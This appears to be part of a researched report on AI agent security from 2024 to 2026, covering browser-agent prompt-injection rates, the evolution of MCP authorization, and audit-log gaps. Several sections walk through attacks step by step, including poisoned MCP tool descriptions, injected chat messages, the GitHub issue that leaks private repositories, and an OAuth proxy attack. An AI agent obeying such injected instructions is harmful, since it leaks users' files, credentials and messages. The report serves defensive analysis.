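| By August 2026 | Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| By August 2026 | Opus 5 in Chrome | Same attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

With the safeguards of November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time in Anthropic's first test and 16.7% of the time in its second. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company replaced the first test with one that used stronger attacks because none of the old attacks still worked against Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic had also changed how it graded results, so the stronger attacks may not account for the whole difference.

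The safeguards were also much less effective on the new test. In November they had prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5, but they prevented only about a twentieth of such attacks by the professional testers. They probably recognised the kinds of attack in the old test but missed unfamiliar ones. The 0% for Opus 5 may not last either, because Anthropic had been improving the model and its safeguards against known attacks, and the result is weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet.

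The denominators differ too. Anthropic's newer rates include only attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the malicious page. An agent that explores less may encounter fewer attacks, so its rate may overstate its risk in practice. OpenAI's 31 scenarios had all worked before, so the 62% figure does not estimate how often a random attack would succeed.

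An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts, but in practice attempts are not independent. If they were, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a chart of results from an injection benchmark called ART. The success rate against Mythos Preview rose from 0.6% with one attempt to 4.8% with 100, compared with about 45% if the attempts had been independent. The successes were probably concentrated in a few scenarios, and an attacker who found one of those could use it repeatedly.

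Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, and they show progress. The notes on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, report that single attack attempts in computer-use environments succeeded about 0.4% of the time against that model, compared with 18–20% against Opus 4.6 and 12–14% against Sonnet 4.6. In browser use without safeguards, one case in 148 succeeded, too few for a precise rate.

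Newer models are not always more robust. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on the company's computer-use safety tests, although it had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark.

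OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for GPT-5.6 depended heavily on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through the chat and higher rates for attacks through tools and outside content. Browser agents mainly face the second kind, so a single prompt-injection score can be misleading.

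### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Neither company expects to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it was difficult to give firm guarantees. Anthropic had written a month earlier that it was far from solved. Both continued to train models against new attacks to try to make them rarer and more expensive. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that some outside experts go further and regard the risk as part of how these products work.

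The remaining option is to limit what a successful injection can achieve, as David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had advised. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI took the same approach in its March 2026 guidance and observed that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people through plausible requests.

Since 1995, the same-origin policy in ordinary browsers has stopped one website from reading another's data, so a malicious page can't read the email open in the next tab. A browser agent can weaken this protection because it is allowed to read both pages. University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026, and Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent fetch data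 from another site. The agent could carry data between sites even though the browser's own code still enforced the policy against websites.

One remedy is to give the agent access only to the sites that a task requires. An agent that books a restaurant table might need the restaurant's site and the user's calendar. If a malicious review on the restaurant's site contained instructions to fetch the user's bank statements, the agent could not reach them even if it obeyed. It could still make a bad booking or reveal calendar entries. Logged-out mode applies the same idea to accounts, as did Anthropic's October 2024 advice to keep sensitive data away from the model.

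For businesses, some of this control has moved to administrators. On Enterprise plans, they can limit Claude in Chrome to approved domains. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with enterprise access off by default, according to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*. Companies that turn it on can restrict websites, desktop applications, uploads and downloads, and choose which actions a person must confirm.

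These limits work best for narrow tasks. An agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so an attacker who asks it to forward a document needs only the permissions the agent already has for its job. A company could allow replies only to existing contacts, but then the agent could not answer new customers. If it allows replies to anyone, the remaining protection is to have the user confirm each message, which depends on the user checking the recipient and the attachment every time.

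## MCP and other agent protocols, 2024 to 2026

A browser agent reaches a service through web pages made for people. Many services also let software connect directly, but until late 2024 each AI application usually needed separate code for each service. Five applications and twenty services could require 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service adds support once, so the same set needs only 25 implementations. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose on 25 November 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024).

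OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted MCP by spring 2025, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP development kits more than 400 million times a month, and Claude's directory listed over 950 MCP servers. A weakness in MCP's design can therefore appear in many companies' products at once.

### From discovery to call

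The AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is called the host. A server is a program that offers the host tools or data. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server. Local servers run on the user's computer and usually exchange text with the host through standard input and output (stdio). Remote servers run elsewhere, and clients reach them over the web.

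Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* follows a connection to a server that provides weather reports:

1. The user adds the server to the host, which creates a client for it.
2. The client and the server agree on a version of the protocol and on the features they will use.
3. The client requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description for the model and the inputs it accepts, as in function calling.
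4. The host combines these tools with those of every other connected server and gives the model the whole list.
5. The user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model requests the weather tool with that city as the location, and the host passes the request to the server.
6. The server returns the temperature and conditions as text, which the host adds to the conversation.

Since July 2026 the second step has no longer been a separate exchange, because every request carries the version and features with it.

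Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But in the fourth step, text from all the servers reaches the same model, so a server that can't see the others can still write something that changes how the model uses them.

### Authorization, version by version

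MCP launched without authentication, which establishes who is connecting, or authorization, which determines what they may do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), the designers were considering ways to add both, and developers could agree on their own schemes in the meantime. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) required hosts to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce this.

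The omission was more reasonable than it sounds, because Claude Desktop supported only local servers at first, and a local server that communicates only with its host has little need to check who is calling. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* promised toolkits for remote servers later. However, the first version of the protocol already included a way to connect over the web, so a developer could put a server online with no standard way to check who was calling.

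The 26 March 2025 version of MCP added an authorization framework that uses OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The service issues a token, a string of characters that the program presents with each request. Anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, so much of the later work on MCP was about keeping tokens away from the wrong server.

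| Version | Days after launch | Main additions to authorization | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 0 | None | No standard |
| 26 March 2025 | 121 | OAuth 2.1 framework | Optional |
| 18 June 2025 | 205 | Clients must name the server a token is for | Optional |
| 25 November 2025 | 365 | Clients can request permissions step by step | Optional |
| 28 July 2026 | 610 | Clients must check who issued a login response, if it names the issuer | Optional |

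The June change addressed malicious servers that try to collect tokens meant for legitimate ones. The changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required clients requesting a token to name the server they intend to use it with. Servers must also reject tokens issued for other servers.

In November, Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent. A client can start with permission to read files, for example, and request permission to change them only when a task needs it, which makes a stolen token less useful.

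The July 2026 version addressed a "mix-up" attack. An MCP client may use dozens of login services, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to make the client send the attacker a login code that an honest service issued. The client must now record which service it sent the user to and check that the response names the same one. Model Context Protocol (2026) presented this as fixing the vulnerability, but login services are only encouraged to include their names. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lets a client proceed if the name is missing and the service never announced that it would send one. The maintainers expect to require the name in a future version.

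The same release removed sessions, in which a server recognised a returning client by an identifier. Someone who stole the identifier could impersonate the user if the server checked nothing else. To keep track of something such as a shopping basket, a server now gives the model a reference number to pass back with later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) argued that this often works better because the model can see the number and use it across tools. But an injected instruction could get the model to reveal the number, so a server that accepts it as proof of identity would again allow impersonation. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July changelog, also documented shared names for tracing data, which MCP had lacked.

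Authorization is still optional, as it should be for servers like a public weather service, which has no accounts to protect. The protocol has no way to distinguish such a server from one that holds a company's payroll, so whoever sets up the server decides whether to require authorization.

A new version also protects users only after developers adopt it. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version.

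### Four months or six

According to its changelogs, MCP added authorization on 26 March 2025, four months (121 days) after launch. VentureBeat wrote in January 2026 that authorization had arrived six months after widespread deployment. That cannot be right, because six months before the March release was late September 2024, two months before MCP was public.

The error probably came from VentureBeat's earlier coverage. In October 2025, VentureBeat wrote that authorization frameworks had arrived "just six months ago", which was about right, and months after widespread deployment. The January article seems to have merged the two statements. The October article also dates OAuth 2.0 to March and OAuth 2.1 to June, but the March version already used 2.1.

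The correction doesn't improve MCP's reputation much. Developers had time in those four months to publish servers without any standard check on callers, and they could still do so afterwards.

### Servers that answered anyone

In July 2025, about four months after authorization became available, the security company Knostic scanned the internet for MCP servers and found 1,862 exposed. VentureBeat reports that Knostic tested 119 of them and that all responded without credentials.

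Knostic tested only 119 of the 1,862 exposed servers, though people often quote the larger number as if it had tested them all. If it chose the 119 at random, then with 95% confidence at least 97.5% of the exposed servers, or about 1,800, would have answered anyone. The result is much weaker evidence about the rest if Knostic chose the servers that looked easiest.

A server that responded also wasn't necessarily dangerous. Some may have offered only public documentation, and others may have been abandoned experiments. The count does show that many servers already online weren't using the optional standard. VentureBeat took the scan results to suggest that most of the exposure was accidental, but a count of open servers can't show what their owners intended.

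### Poisoned tool descriptions

On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, published an attack that authorization would not have stopped. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a malicious server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to put the contents of private files in an extra text field. When a user of the coding agent Cursor asked for a sum, the agent read a login key and a file of credentials for other MCP servers, and sent both with the numbers.

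Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified version of the inputs. The key wasn't visible even in the extended view, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

In a second test, the attacker's tool never ran. The researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one whose tool description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named another recipient. A log of tool calls would have shown only calls to the trusted tool, with the attacker's address among the inputs.

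Hosts can show users a server's tool descriptions before they approve it, but the server can change them later. Invariant Labs used this in an attack on WhatsApp, published six days after the first one. At installation, the malicious server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time it started, it supplied a new description that told the model to redirect WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and attach the user's chat history. Cursor again asked for confirmation, but the message appeared to be just "Hi" because the stolen text was far off to the right and the scrollbar was hidden (Invariant Labs, *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, 2025).

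A sandbox around the malicious server would not have helped, since the server only supplied text. Invariant Labs recommended that hosts store a fingerprint of each approved description and use it to check that the description hasn't changed. This would catch the WhatsApp attack but not the calculator, which was malicious from the start. The company also recommended stricter limits on how data moves between servers, and it sells software for that purpose. It published no success rates for either attack.

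None of the MCP changelogs from March 2025 to July 2026 lists a rule that hosts must check tool descriptions or seek new approval when one changes. The March 2025 version let servers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but a malicious server can label any tool read-only. Leaving these checks to hosts may be reasonable because honest developers often revise descriptions, and a prompt for every correction would add to approval fatigue. A host could reduce the number of prompts by asking again only when the new description mentions other tools or files.

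Tool descriptions, which OpenAI's moderation also skips, have had less attention from the protocol's maintainers than tokens have.

### Instructions in fetched data

Two days after publishing the WhatsApp attack, Invariant Labs added a version that doesn't require the attacker to get a server installed. The attacker only sends the victim a message, which the trusted WhatsApp server returns with the others when the victim asks the agent to list recent chats. Invariant Labs wrote the message to look like the end of one chat record followed by a separate, important instruction. Cursor followed the instruction and leaked the victim's contacts the next time it sent a message.

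The researchers had to adapt their text to its surroundings, and found this attack somewhat harder than poisoning a tool description. They suggest that models may have learned to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, training has helped, but not enough to prevent this attack.

Attackers can also use servers from well-known companies to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a flaw in a server that Anthropic wrote for the workplace chat service Slack. An injected instruction could make the agent post a link containing private data. Slack fetches links to build previews, so it would send the data to the attacker's site, even if the agent posted the link in a private channel. ChatGPT's image-link leak worked in much the same way. Anthropic no longer maintains the Slack server.

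### Acting with the user's authority

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) described an attack using GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with code repositories. The victim has one public and one private repository. Anyone can report an issue in the public one, and the attacker's issue complains that the project's author isn't well known. It asks for a new chapter about the author that draws on all of the author's repositories. An agent that reads the issue and complies can make private material public.

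heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could access the private repository, which the attacker could not, because it worked through the user's own account. The server used a genuine token that the user had authorised, so its requests would have looked to GitHub like the user's own.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, who found the attack, told DevClass that the flaw was in the architecture, not the server's code (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). Developers could avoid it by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many choose "always allow". Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributed the danger to the combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out. A token restricted to the public repository would have kept the agent from reading private data, but developers who work on both public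 and private repositories would need to switch tokens between tasks.

A related attack tricks a login system instead of a model. In its security guide, Model Context Protocol describes how this can happen with a proxy, a server that connects many clients to another company's service under a single identity. With a calendar as an example, it goes like this:

1. A user connects to the calendar through the proxy and approves the access. The calendar company stores a cookie in the user's browser as a record of the approval.
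2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a return address under the attacker's control, and sends the user a link.
3. The user clicks. The calendar company recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie, and skips its approval screen.
4. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the calendar as the victim.

The calendar company can't tell the attacker's client from the legitimate one because the proxy presents the same identity for both. The guide now requires the proxy itself to get approval for each client. Unlike the GitHub attack, this one has a complete fix, because ordinary code decides whether a client is approved.

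### A flaw in a login tool

MCP's authorization also required more code, which developers could get wrong. A program called mcp-remote connects hosts to remote servers and handles the OAuth login. A flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. The security company JFrog, quoted in VentureBeat, explained that an untrusted server could run commands on the user's machine when mcp-remote connected to it.

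The protocol's security guide describes how a login can lead to this kind of attack. The server supplies a web address where the user is supposed to log in. If the client opens the address through a shell, the shell runs any part of it that it treats as a command. The guide now forbids clients from opening addresses this way.

VentureBeat reported in October 2025 that mcp-remote had been downloaded more than 500,000 times, but in January 2026 it gave the figure as 437,000. The two totals can't both be right if they cover the same period, and neither measures how many people connected to a malicious server.

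In January, VentureBeat attributed this flaw in mcp-remote and two others, in Anthropic's MCP Inspector and in extensions for Claude Code, to MCP's optional authentication. That explanation fits the other two, which accepted connections without checking who was connecting, but not the mcp-remote flaw, in which the user's own software contacted the attacker. Mandatory login would have sent more people through the faulty step.

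### The dispute over local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command from the host's settings with the user's privileges. Whoever writes that command can therefore read the user's files or install other software without exploiting a flaw. The security company OX Security objected to this in 2026, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected.

Anthropic's answer is right for a developer who types the command on a personal laptop. The developer could have run the same program without MCP, so the protocol grants no new access. Filtering out dangerous commands would help little, because many legitimate servers are Python programs, and the command that starts one doesn't show what it will do. The protocol's security guide likewise states that stdio is not inherently vulnerable.

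If a company's website lets customers add MCP servers to an AI assistant and passes whatever they enter to the same code, a stranger can run commands on the company's computers. MCP itself is unchanged, but the command now runs on a machine that doesn't belong to the person who wrote it. The guide describes this danger for separate services that start local servers on behalf of others. The company may be at fault, but if many companies make the same mistake with the same kit, a safer default in the kit would prevent more harm than warning each of them.

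A user who installs a server with one click, from a command that someone else wrote, falls between these two cases. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) reports that the November 2025 update called for explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. Under the guide's current text, a client with one-click installation must show the full, exact command, warn that it runs code, and let the user cancel. The guide recommends running the server in a sandbox but does not require it.

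Consent is a weak protection here. Most testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts approved even a plainly dangerous command, and an installation command can look ordinary while it downloads something harmful. On the customer website, a consent screen would give no protection, because the attacker would be the one giving consent.

Anthropic is right that the mechanism works as intended, but that doesn't show that the default is a good one. A sandbox that gives each local server access to only the folders and sites it needs would address most of the risk in both cases. It would also break some useful servers until their users granted more access, which is presumably why the guide only recommends sandboxing.

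### Where the 92% came from

The best-known number about MCP security comes from Pynt, which sells security software. VentureBeat reported it as a 92% probability of exploitation for anyone using ten MCP plugins. Read literally, this would mean that attackers had broken into nearly every such setup.

Pynt (2025) recorded whether each of 281 popular MCP setups could take sensitive actions, such as running code or changing files, and whether it accepted input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages. It found that 72% could take sensitive actions, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% did both, and called the last group "high risk". Yosef's chart in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* labels the 92% figure "high-risk" too. In the blog version, Pynt calls the same figure "exploitation risk", and VentureBeat uses similar wording.

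The number is therefore how often a group of ten servers would have both traits somewhere among them. To succeed, an attack would still have to reach the agent, the model would have to follow it, and any confirmation step would have to fail.

Pynt did not disclose its formula, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, but the figures allow a reconstruction. Suppose that someone picks *n* servers at random. The chance that both traits appear somewhere in the group is

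1 − *a*ⁿ − *b*ⁿ + *c*ⁿ

where *a* is the share of servers that can't take sensitive actions, *b* the share that accept no untrusted input, and *c* the share with neither trait. As Pynt words its findings, the 9% with both traits are already part of the 72% and the 13%. That gives *a* = 0.28, *b* = 0.87 and *c* = 0.24. If the 9% are a separate group on top of the other two, then *a* = 0.19, *b* = 0.78 and *c* = 0.06.

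| Servers | Pynt's figure | 9% included in the 72% and 13% | 9% added on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

The last column matches Pynt's figures at every point, so Pynt very probably calculated them this way. Either Pynt described the shares imprecisely, and 81% of servers could take sensitive actions while 22% accepted untrusted input, or it counted the 9% twice. If the published shares are right, the figure for ten servers should be 75%.

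Both versions assume that people choose servers at random, which they don't. Someone who connects an email server and a code runner gets both traits from two servers, while ten servers that only look things up in a company's own databases may never have both. Pynt's more useful finding is that two servers can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Pynt demonstrated this with working examples, including a crafted email that led an agent to run code through a second tool.

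Counts of flaws in server code need similar care. VentureBeat cites a Queen's University study that found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. It also cites the security company Equixly, which found command injection flaws alone in 43% of the popular implementations it examined. Differences in the samples and in what counts as a flaw could account for much of that gap. Automated scanners also raise false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 server repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities it flagged were exploitable. That figure is a share of the flagged flaws, not of the servers an attacker could break into.

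### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an application to tools, while Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. For example, one company's travel agent can hand a hotel booking to another company's agent. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills and the authentication it requires. Agent2Agent included authentication from its first version, using login schemes that web services already supported, whereas MCP had no authentication standard for its first four months. As with MCP, each agent's operator still has to turn on the authentication checks.

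A later version let operators sign their cards cryptographically, which exposes a forged or altered card. Like the fingerprint that Invariant Labs wanted for tool descriptions, a signature doesn't protect against a malicious operator, whose signed card can still contain instructions for the model that reads it.

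## Logs and audit records, 2023 to 2026

After the attack through GitHub's MCP server, GitHub's logs would have shown the victim, not the attacker, reading the private repository. The victim would need a record from the AI system to learn that a stranger's issue had triggered the access.

Harmonic Security's *Securing ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives an office version of the same problem. An employee asks an agent to sort new support tickets and update the customer database. One ticket contains hidden instructions to export the customer list and email it to an outsider, and the agent does both through connections that the employee is entitled to use. Someone investigating the leak would want to know five things:

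- Who asked: the employee, and the time and wording of the request.
- What the model read: the ticket, including the hidden text.
- What it called: the export and the email, with their arguments.
- Who approved: a person, a classifier or a standing rule.
- What changed: which records left the company and where they went.

A log of typed messages is enough to answer the first question, but perhaps none of the others. The employee's request was harmless, and the agent may have replied only that it had sorted the tickets.

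### Three kinds of record

An audit log of AI use lets a customer establish later what happened, so it should be complete, difficult to alter and tied to named people. Providers usually supply the log through a compliance API, which feeds archives, security monitoring and the software that lawyers use to find evidence.

Operational telemetry helps engineers keep software running. With OpenTelemetry, each step of a task produces a record of when it started and finished, and a shared identifier links the steps into a trace. Engineers can then see which step was slow, failed or cost too much, often without storing any of the text.

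The provider also monitors for misuse by customers who break its rules and by outsiders who have stolen a customer's account. The customer may never see the records from this monitoring.

*Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) traces three streams of data from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anonymous counts of feature use go to OpenAI and contain no code, prompts or file paths. Optional OpenTelemetry data goes to a system that the customer runs. Logs on OpenAI's servers contain prompts and responses, but only enterprise customers can export them. These streams are easy to confuse. A manager who sees a dashboard of Codex use could reasonably assume that the company has logs when it has only the counts.

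### ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, in 2023. The plan's compliance API came out more than six months later, on 18 July 2024, according to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). The API let administrators export time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files, saved memories and the set-up of custom GPTs. Eight outside products could collect this data, for example to archive it or to find and delete medical information.

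The lag is surprising because this was ordinary typed chat, and OpenAI already stored conversations so users could reopen them. Customers had no way to export them in bulk.

In December 2025 OpenAI moved the API into a larger Compliance Logs Platform, which delivers unalterable log files within minutes. OpenAI also added records of logins, changes by administrators and Codex use. The Codex records came 239 days after Codex CLI's release.

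Administrators' changes are worth logging because someone may loosen a rule shortly before an agent does damage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announced on 11 September 2026 that audit logs record changes made through the interface for Codex policies. Administrators had been able to use that interface since at least 11 June.

According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the platform keeps logs for only 30 days. If an agent leaks a customer list on 1 March and the company finds out on 15 April, the logs of the leak are gone unless someone has already copied them elsewhere.

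Those copies can also fail when OpenAI changes how it provides logs. It released a new system for conversation logs in March 2026 and removed the old route in June. A customer whose partner had not switched by then would have stopped receiving conversations, perhaps without noticing. In November, OpenAI's documentation listed only Relativity as a partner supporting the new logs. That list may be out of date, since the software company Elastic's product also collects conversation messages.

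An archive may also lack the files an investigator most wants. Arctera's *Activities Captured* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files and replies among the data that the company's archiving product collects from ChatGPT. Because of limits in the API, the product misses uploads that have expired and files that ChatGPT generates, so a lawyer could find a request for a spreadsheet of clients but not the spreadsheet itself.

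### A browser that never got compliance logs

Atlas, the browser that OpenAI released in October 2025, sent no data to the Compliance API and did not connect to companies' security monitoring. In *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise*, OpenAI warned customers that controls from the rest of their workspace did not automatically apply to Atlas. A company's rules on retaining and deleting data might not cover the agent's activity. OpenAI told customers not to use Atlas with regulated or confidential data.

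Despite the warning, every workspace on the cheaper Business plan had Atlas from the start, while Enterprise customers had it only after an administrator turned it on. Business customers cannot use the compliance platform, so they could not have exported Atlas logs even if Atlas had produced them.

The switch that let enterprise administrators disable the agent in Atlas also disabled it in ChatGPT, so a company that wanted to allow Atlas as a plain browser had to give up the agent in both.

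On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. In late July, its page for business customers still listed the logs as missing, so the coverage lag has no end date.

OpenAI could release logging alongside a product when it chose to. On 11 June 2026, it began giving Enterprise customers access to Library, where they could store and reuse files. The Compliance API could export and delete those files from the same day. However, files are easier to log than an agent's actions in a browser.

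### What replaced Atlas

OpenAI moved Atlas's agent features into a new desktop app. In *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, Stan (2026) describes the app's built-in browser, which can log in to accounts and download files, and a second browser on OpenAI's servers where agents work remotely. The app also includes ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks.

Logging is better than it was for Atlas, but accounts differ on how much. In July 2026 Harmonic Security, citing OpenAI's FAQ for administrators, reported that the compliance logs held messages and replies from Chat, Work and Codex but no files, actions or tool calls. In the support ticket example, the logs would show the employee's request and the agent's reply, but not the export or the email.

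Elastic describes fuller records, including tool calls in the Codex logs and, in another log, requests to connected apps and the apps' responses. Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, also lists queries to connected apps and their results, along with the contents of uploaded files. If the customer database was connected as an app, an investigator might find the export in these records.

OpenAI may have added log types after July, or its FAQ may have described only some of them. The three vendors also have commercial interests, since gaps in OpenAI's logs make Harmonic's product more attractive, while detailed logs make Elastic's and Enkrypt's integrations more attractive. None of this establishes that the logs record which pages an agent visits or which buttons it clicks, the actions that made Atlas hard to audit.

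It is also unclear whether the compliance logs include work done on the user's own machine. OpenAI wrote on 16 July that cloud conversations in Work sync between devices but local ones stay on the user's computer. That statement is about syncing, so the logs might still receive a copy of local conversations.

### Claude Cowork and Claude Code

Anthropic's Cowork had a similar gap. MintMCP's *Claude Cowork Audit Logging Gap* (26 March 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation that audit logs, the Compliance API and data exports did not capture Cowork activity. This applied to every plan, and conversation histories stayed on employees' computers, where a company's retention rules did not reach them. Anthropic advised customers not to use Cowork for regulated work, much as OpenAI had with Atlas.

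Cowork had OpenTelemetry by then. According to MintMCP, it exported tool names, the number of tokens (fragments of text) processed, times and costs, but not the content or the tools' arguments. In the attack in which Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, telemetry might have shown when a tool ran, but not which files it sent. Anthropic stated that OpenTelemetry did not replace audit logging for compliance. MintMCP sells a product that records some of the missing activity, though on this point it was mostly quoting Anthropic.

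Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that covers both agents for Enterprise customers. The Hacker News dates the change to August 2026. Coverage therefore lagged Cowork by more than four months, even counting only from MintMCP's article, and Claude Code by about 18 months.

Each session now produces a single transcript on Anthropic's servers. The table compares it with the telemetry available for Cowork in March.

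| Question | Telemetry, March 2026 | Session record, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User, if the company had set up single sign-on | Verified user ID and email address |
| What did the model read? | No content | Prompts and the content of web and MCP tool calls |
| What did it call? | Tool names | Tool calls with their content |
| Who approved? | Not listed | Not listed |
| What changed? | Not shown | Only what appears in the transcript |

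The last row describes a limit of any transcript. If an agent runs a script that renames every invoice in a folder, the transcript may show the command and a message that it succeeded, but not the old names. The computer's security software is more likely to record those.

The beta also excluded the web version of Claude Code and sessions run through the Claude Platform (Anthropic's service for developers) or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company whose developers use Claude Code through both Anthropic and Amazon would have records of only some of their work, and an employee could avoid the log by using Amazon's service.

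According to The Hacker News, the transcripts also leave out local settings, activity by other companies' models, and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points), all of which are on the developer's machine. The harness runs locally and Anthropic stores the transcripts on its own servers, so Anthropic has no obvious way to record anything that never reaches those servers.

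If a transcript shows that Claude deleted a directory, an investigator may need the local settings file from that day to learn why the command was allowed to run. The developer may have approved it, written a rule months earlier that allowed it, or turned off permission checks altogether. Auto mode's classifier may also have allowed it. The remedy depends on which of these happened. For Codex, Harmonic Security recommends looking for approval outcomes in local logs, optional telemetry and data from security software on the computer.

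Records also exist only for agents that the company manages. The Hacker News cites a survey of 418 IT and security professionals in which 68% rated their visibility into AI agents as high, but 82% had discovered an agent in the previous year that was unknown to their security, IT or governance staff. A company that sells security for AI agents commissioned the survey, which is a reason for some caution. Still, use of a personal account at work will not appear in the employer's Compliance API, however complete the API becomes.

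By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* also listed a beta for Claude's add-ins in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. The add-ins' records included drafted emails and text from documents. The API still provided administrative and system events for the Claude Platform, but no prompts or responses.

### Traces for developers

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta for developers that exports every agent turn, model call and tool use as a trace. Each trace includes timings, token counts and identifiers in a format that other AI providers also use, so developers can follow a task across agents from several companies in one tool.

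The new traces came nearly two years after developers got computer use through the same platform. A developer whose own software takes the screenshots and performs the clicks can log every one, so the delay matters less than it seems. The traces probably help most with Claude Managed Agents, which Anthropic runs for the developer and which would otherwise be harder to observe.

Anthropic suggests that developers review an agent's traces and give it more access as it proves reliable. This is a sensible use of telemetry, but it doesn't make the traces an audit log. For Managed Agents and ordinary model calls, traces are collected only if someone has set up a destination first, and an investigator can't recover them later if nobody did.

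### Where a trace stops

Even a good agent trace may end at the point where the agent calls an MCP server. The server and the database behind it may each keep a separate log. Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match entries by time, which is easy if the server gets ten calls a day but unworkable if it gets hundreds a second.

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (September 2026), Duraphe argues that MCP has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Duraphe welcomes the July 2026 release, which lets a company decide centrally which agents may reach which systems, using the identity service that manages its employees' accounts. But a list of an agent's permissions doesn't show what it did. Duraphe thinks most companies assume they could find out, and check only when an incident forces them to.

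The criticism is a little too strong, because the July release also documented shared names for tracing data, 610 days after MCP's launch. These let a server recognise a trace identifier that the host passes along, which helps only when both the host and the server record traces. In the GitHub attack, an investigator could then use the server's log to find the conversation in which the agent read the malicious issue. If the server keeps no trace, the host's record shows only the request and whatever the server returned.

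### Zero data retention

So far, more logging has been better for the customer. The provider's misuse monitoring creates a conflict because many companies don't want the provider to keep any of their data.

Under zero data retention, the provider checks prompts and responses and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Banks, hospitals and law firms like this because deleted data can't leak. Without zero data retention, OpenAI usually stores API data for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, according to Magic Mirror Security.

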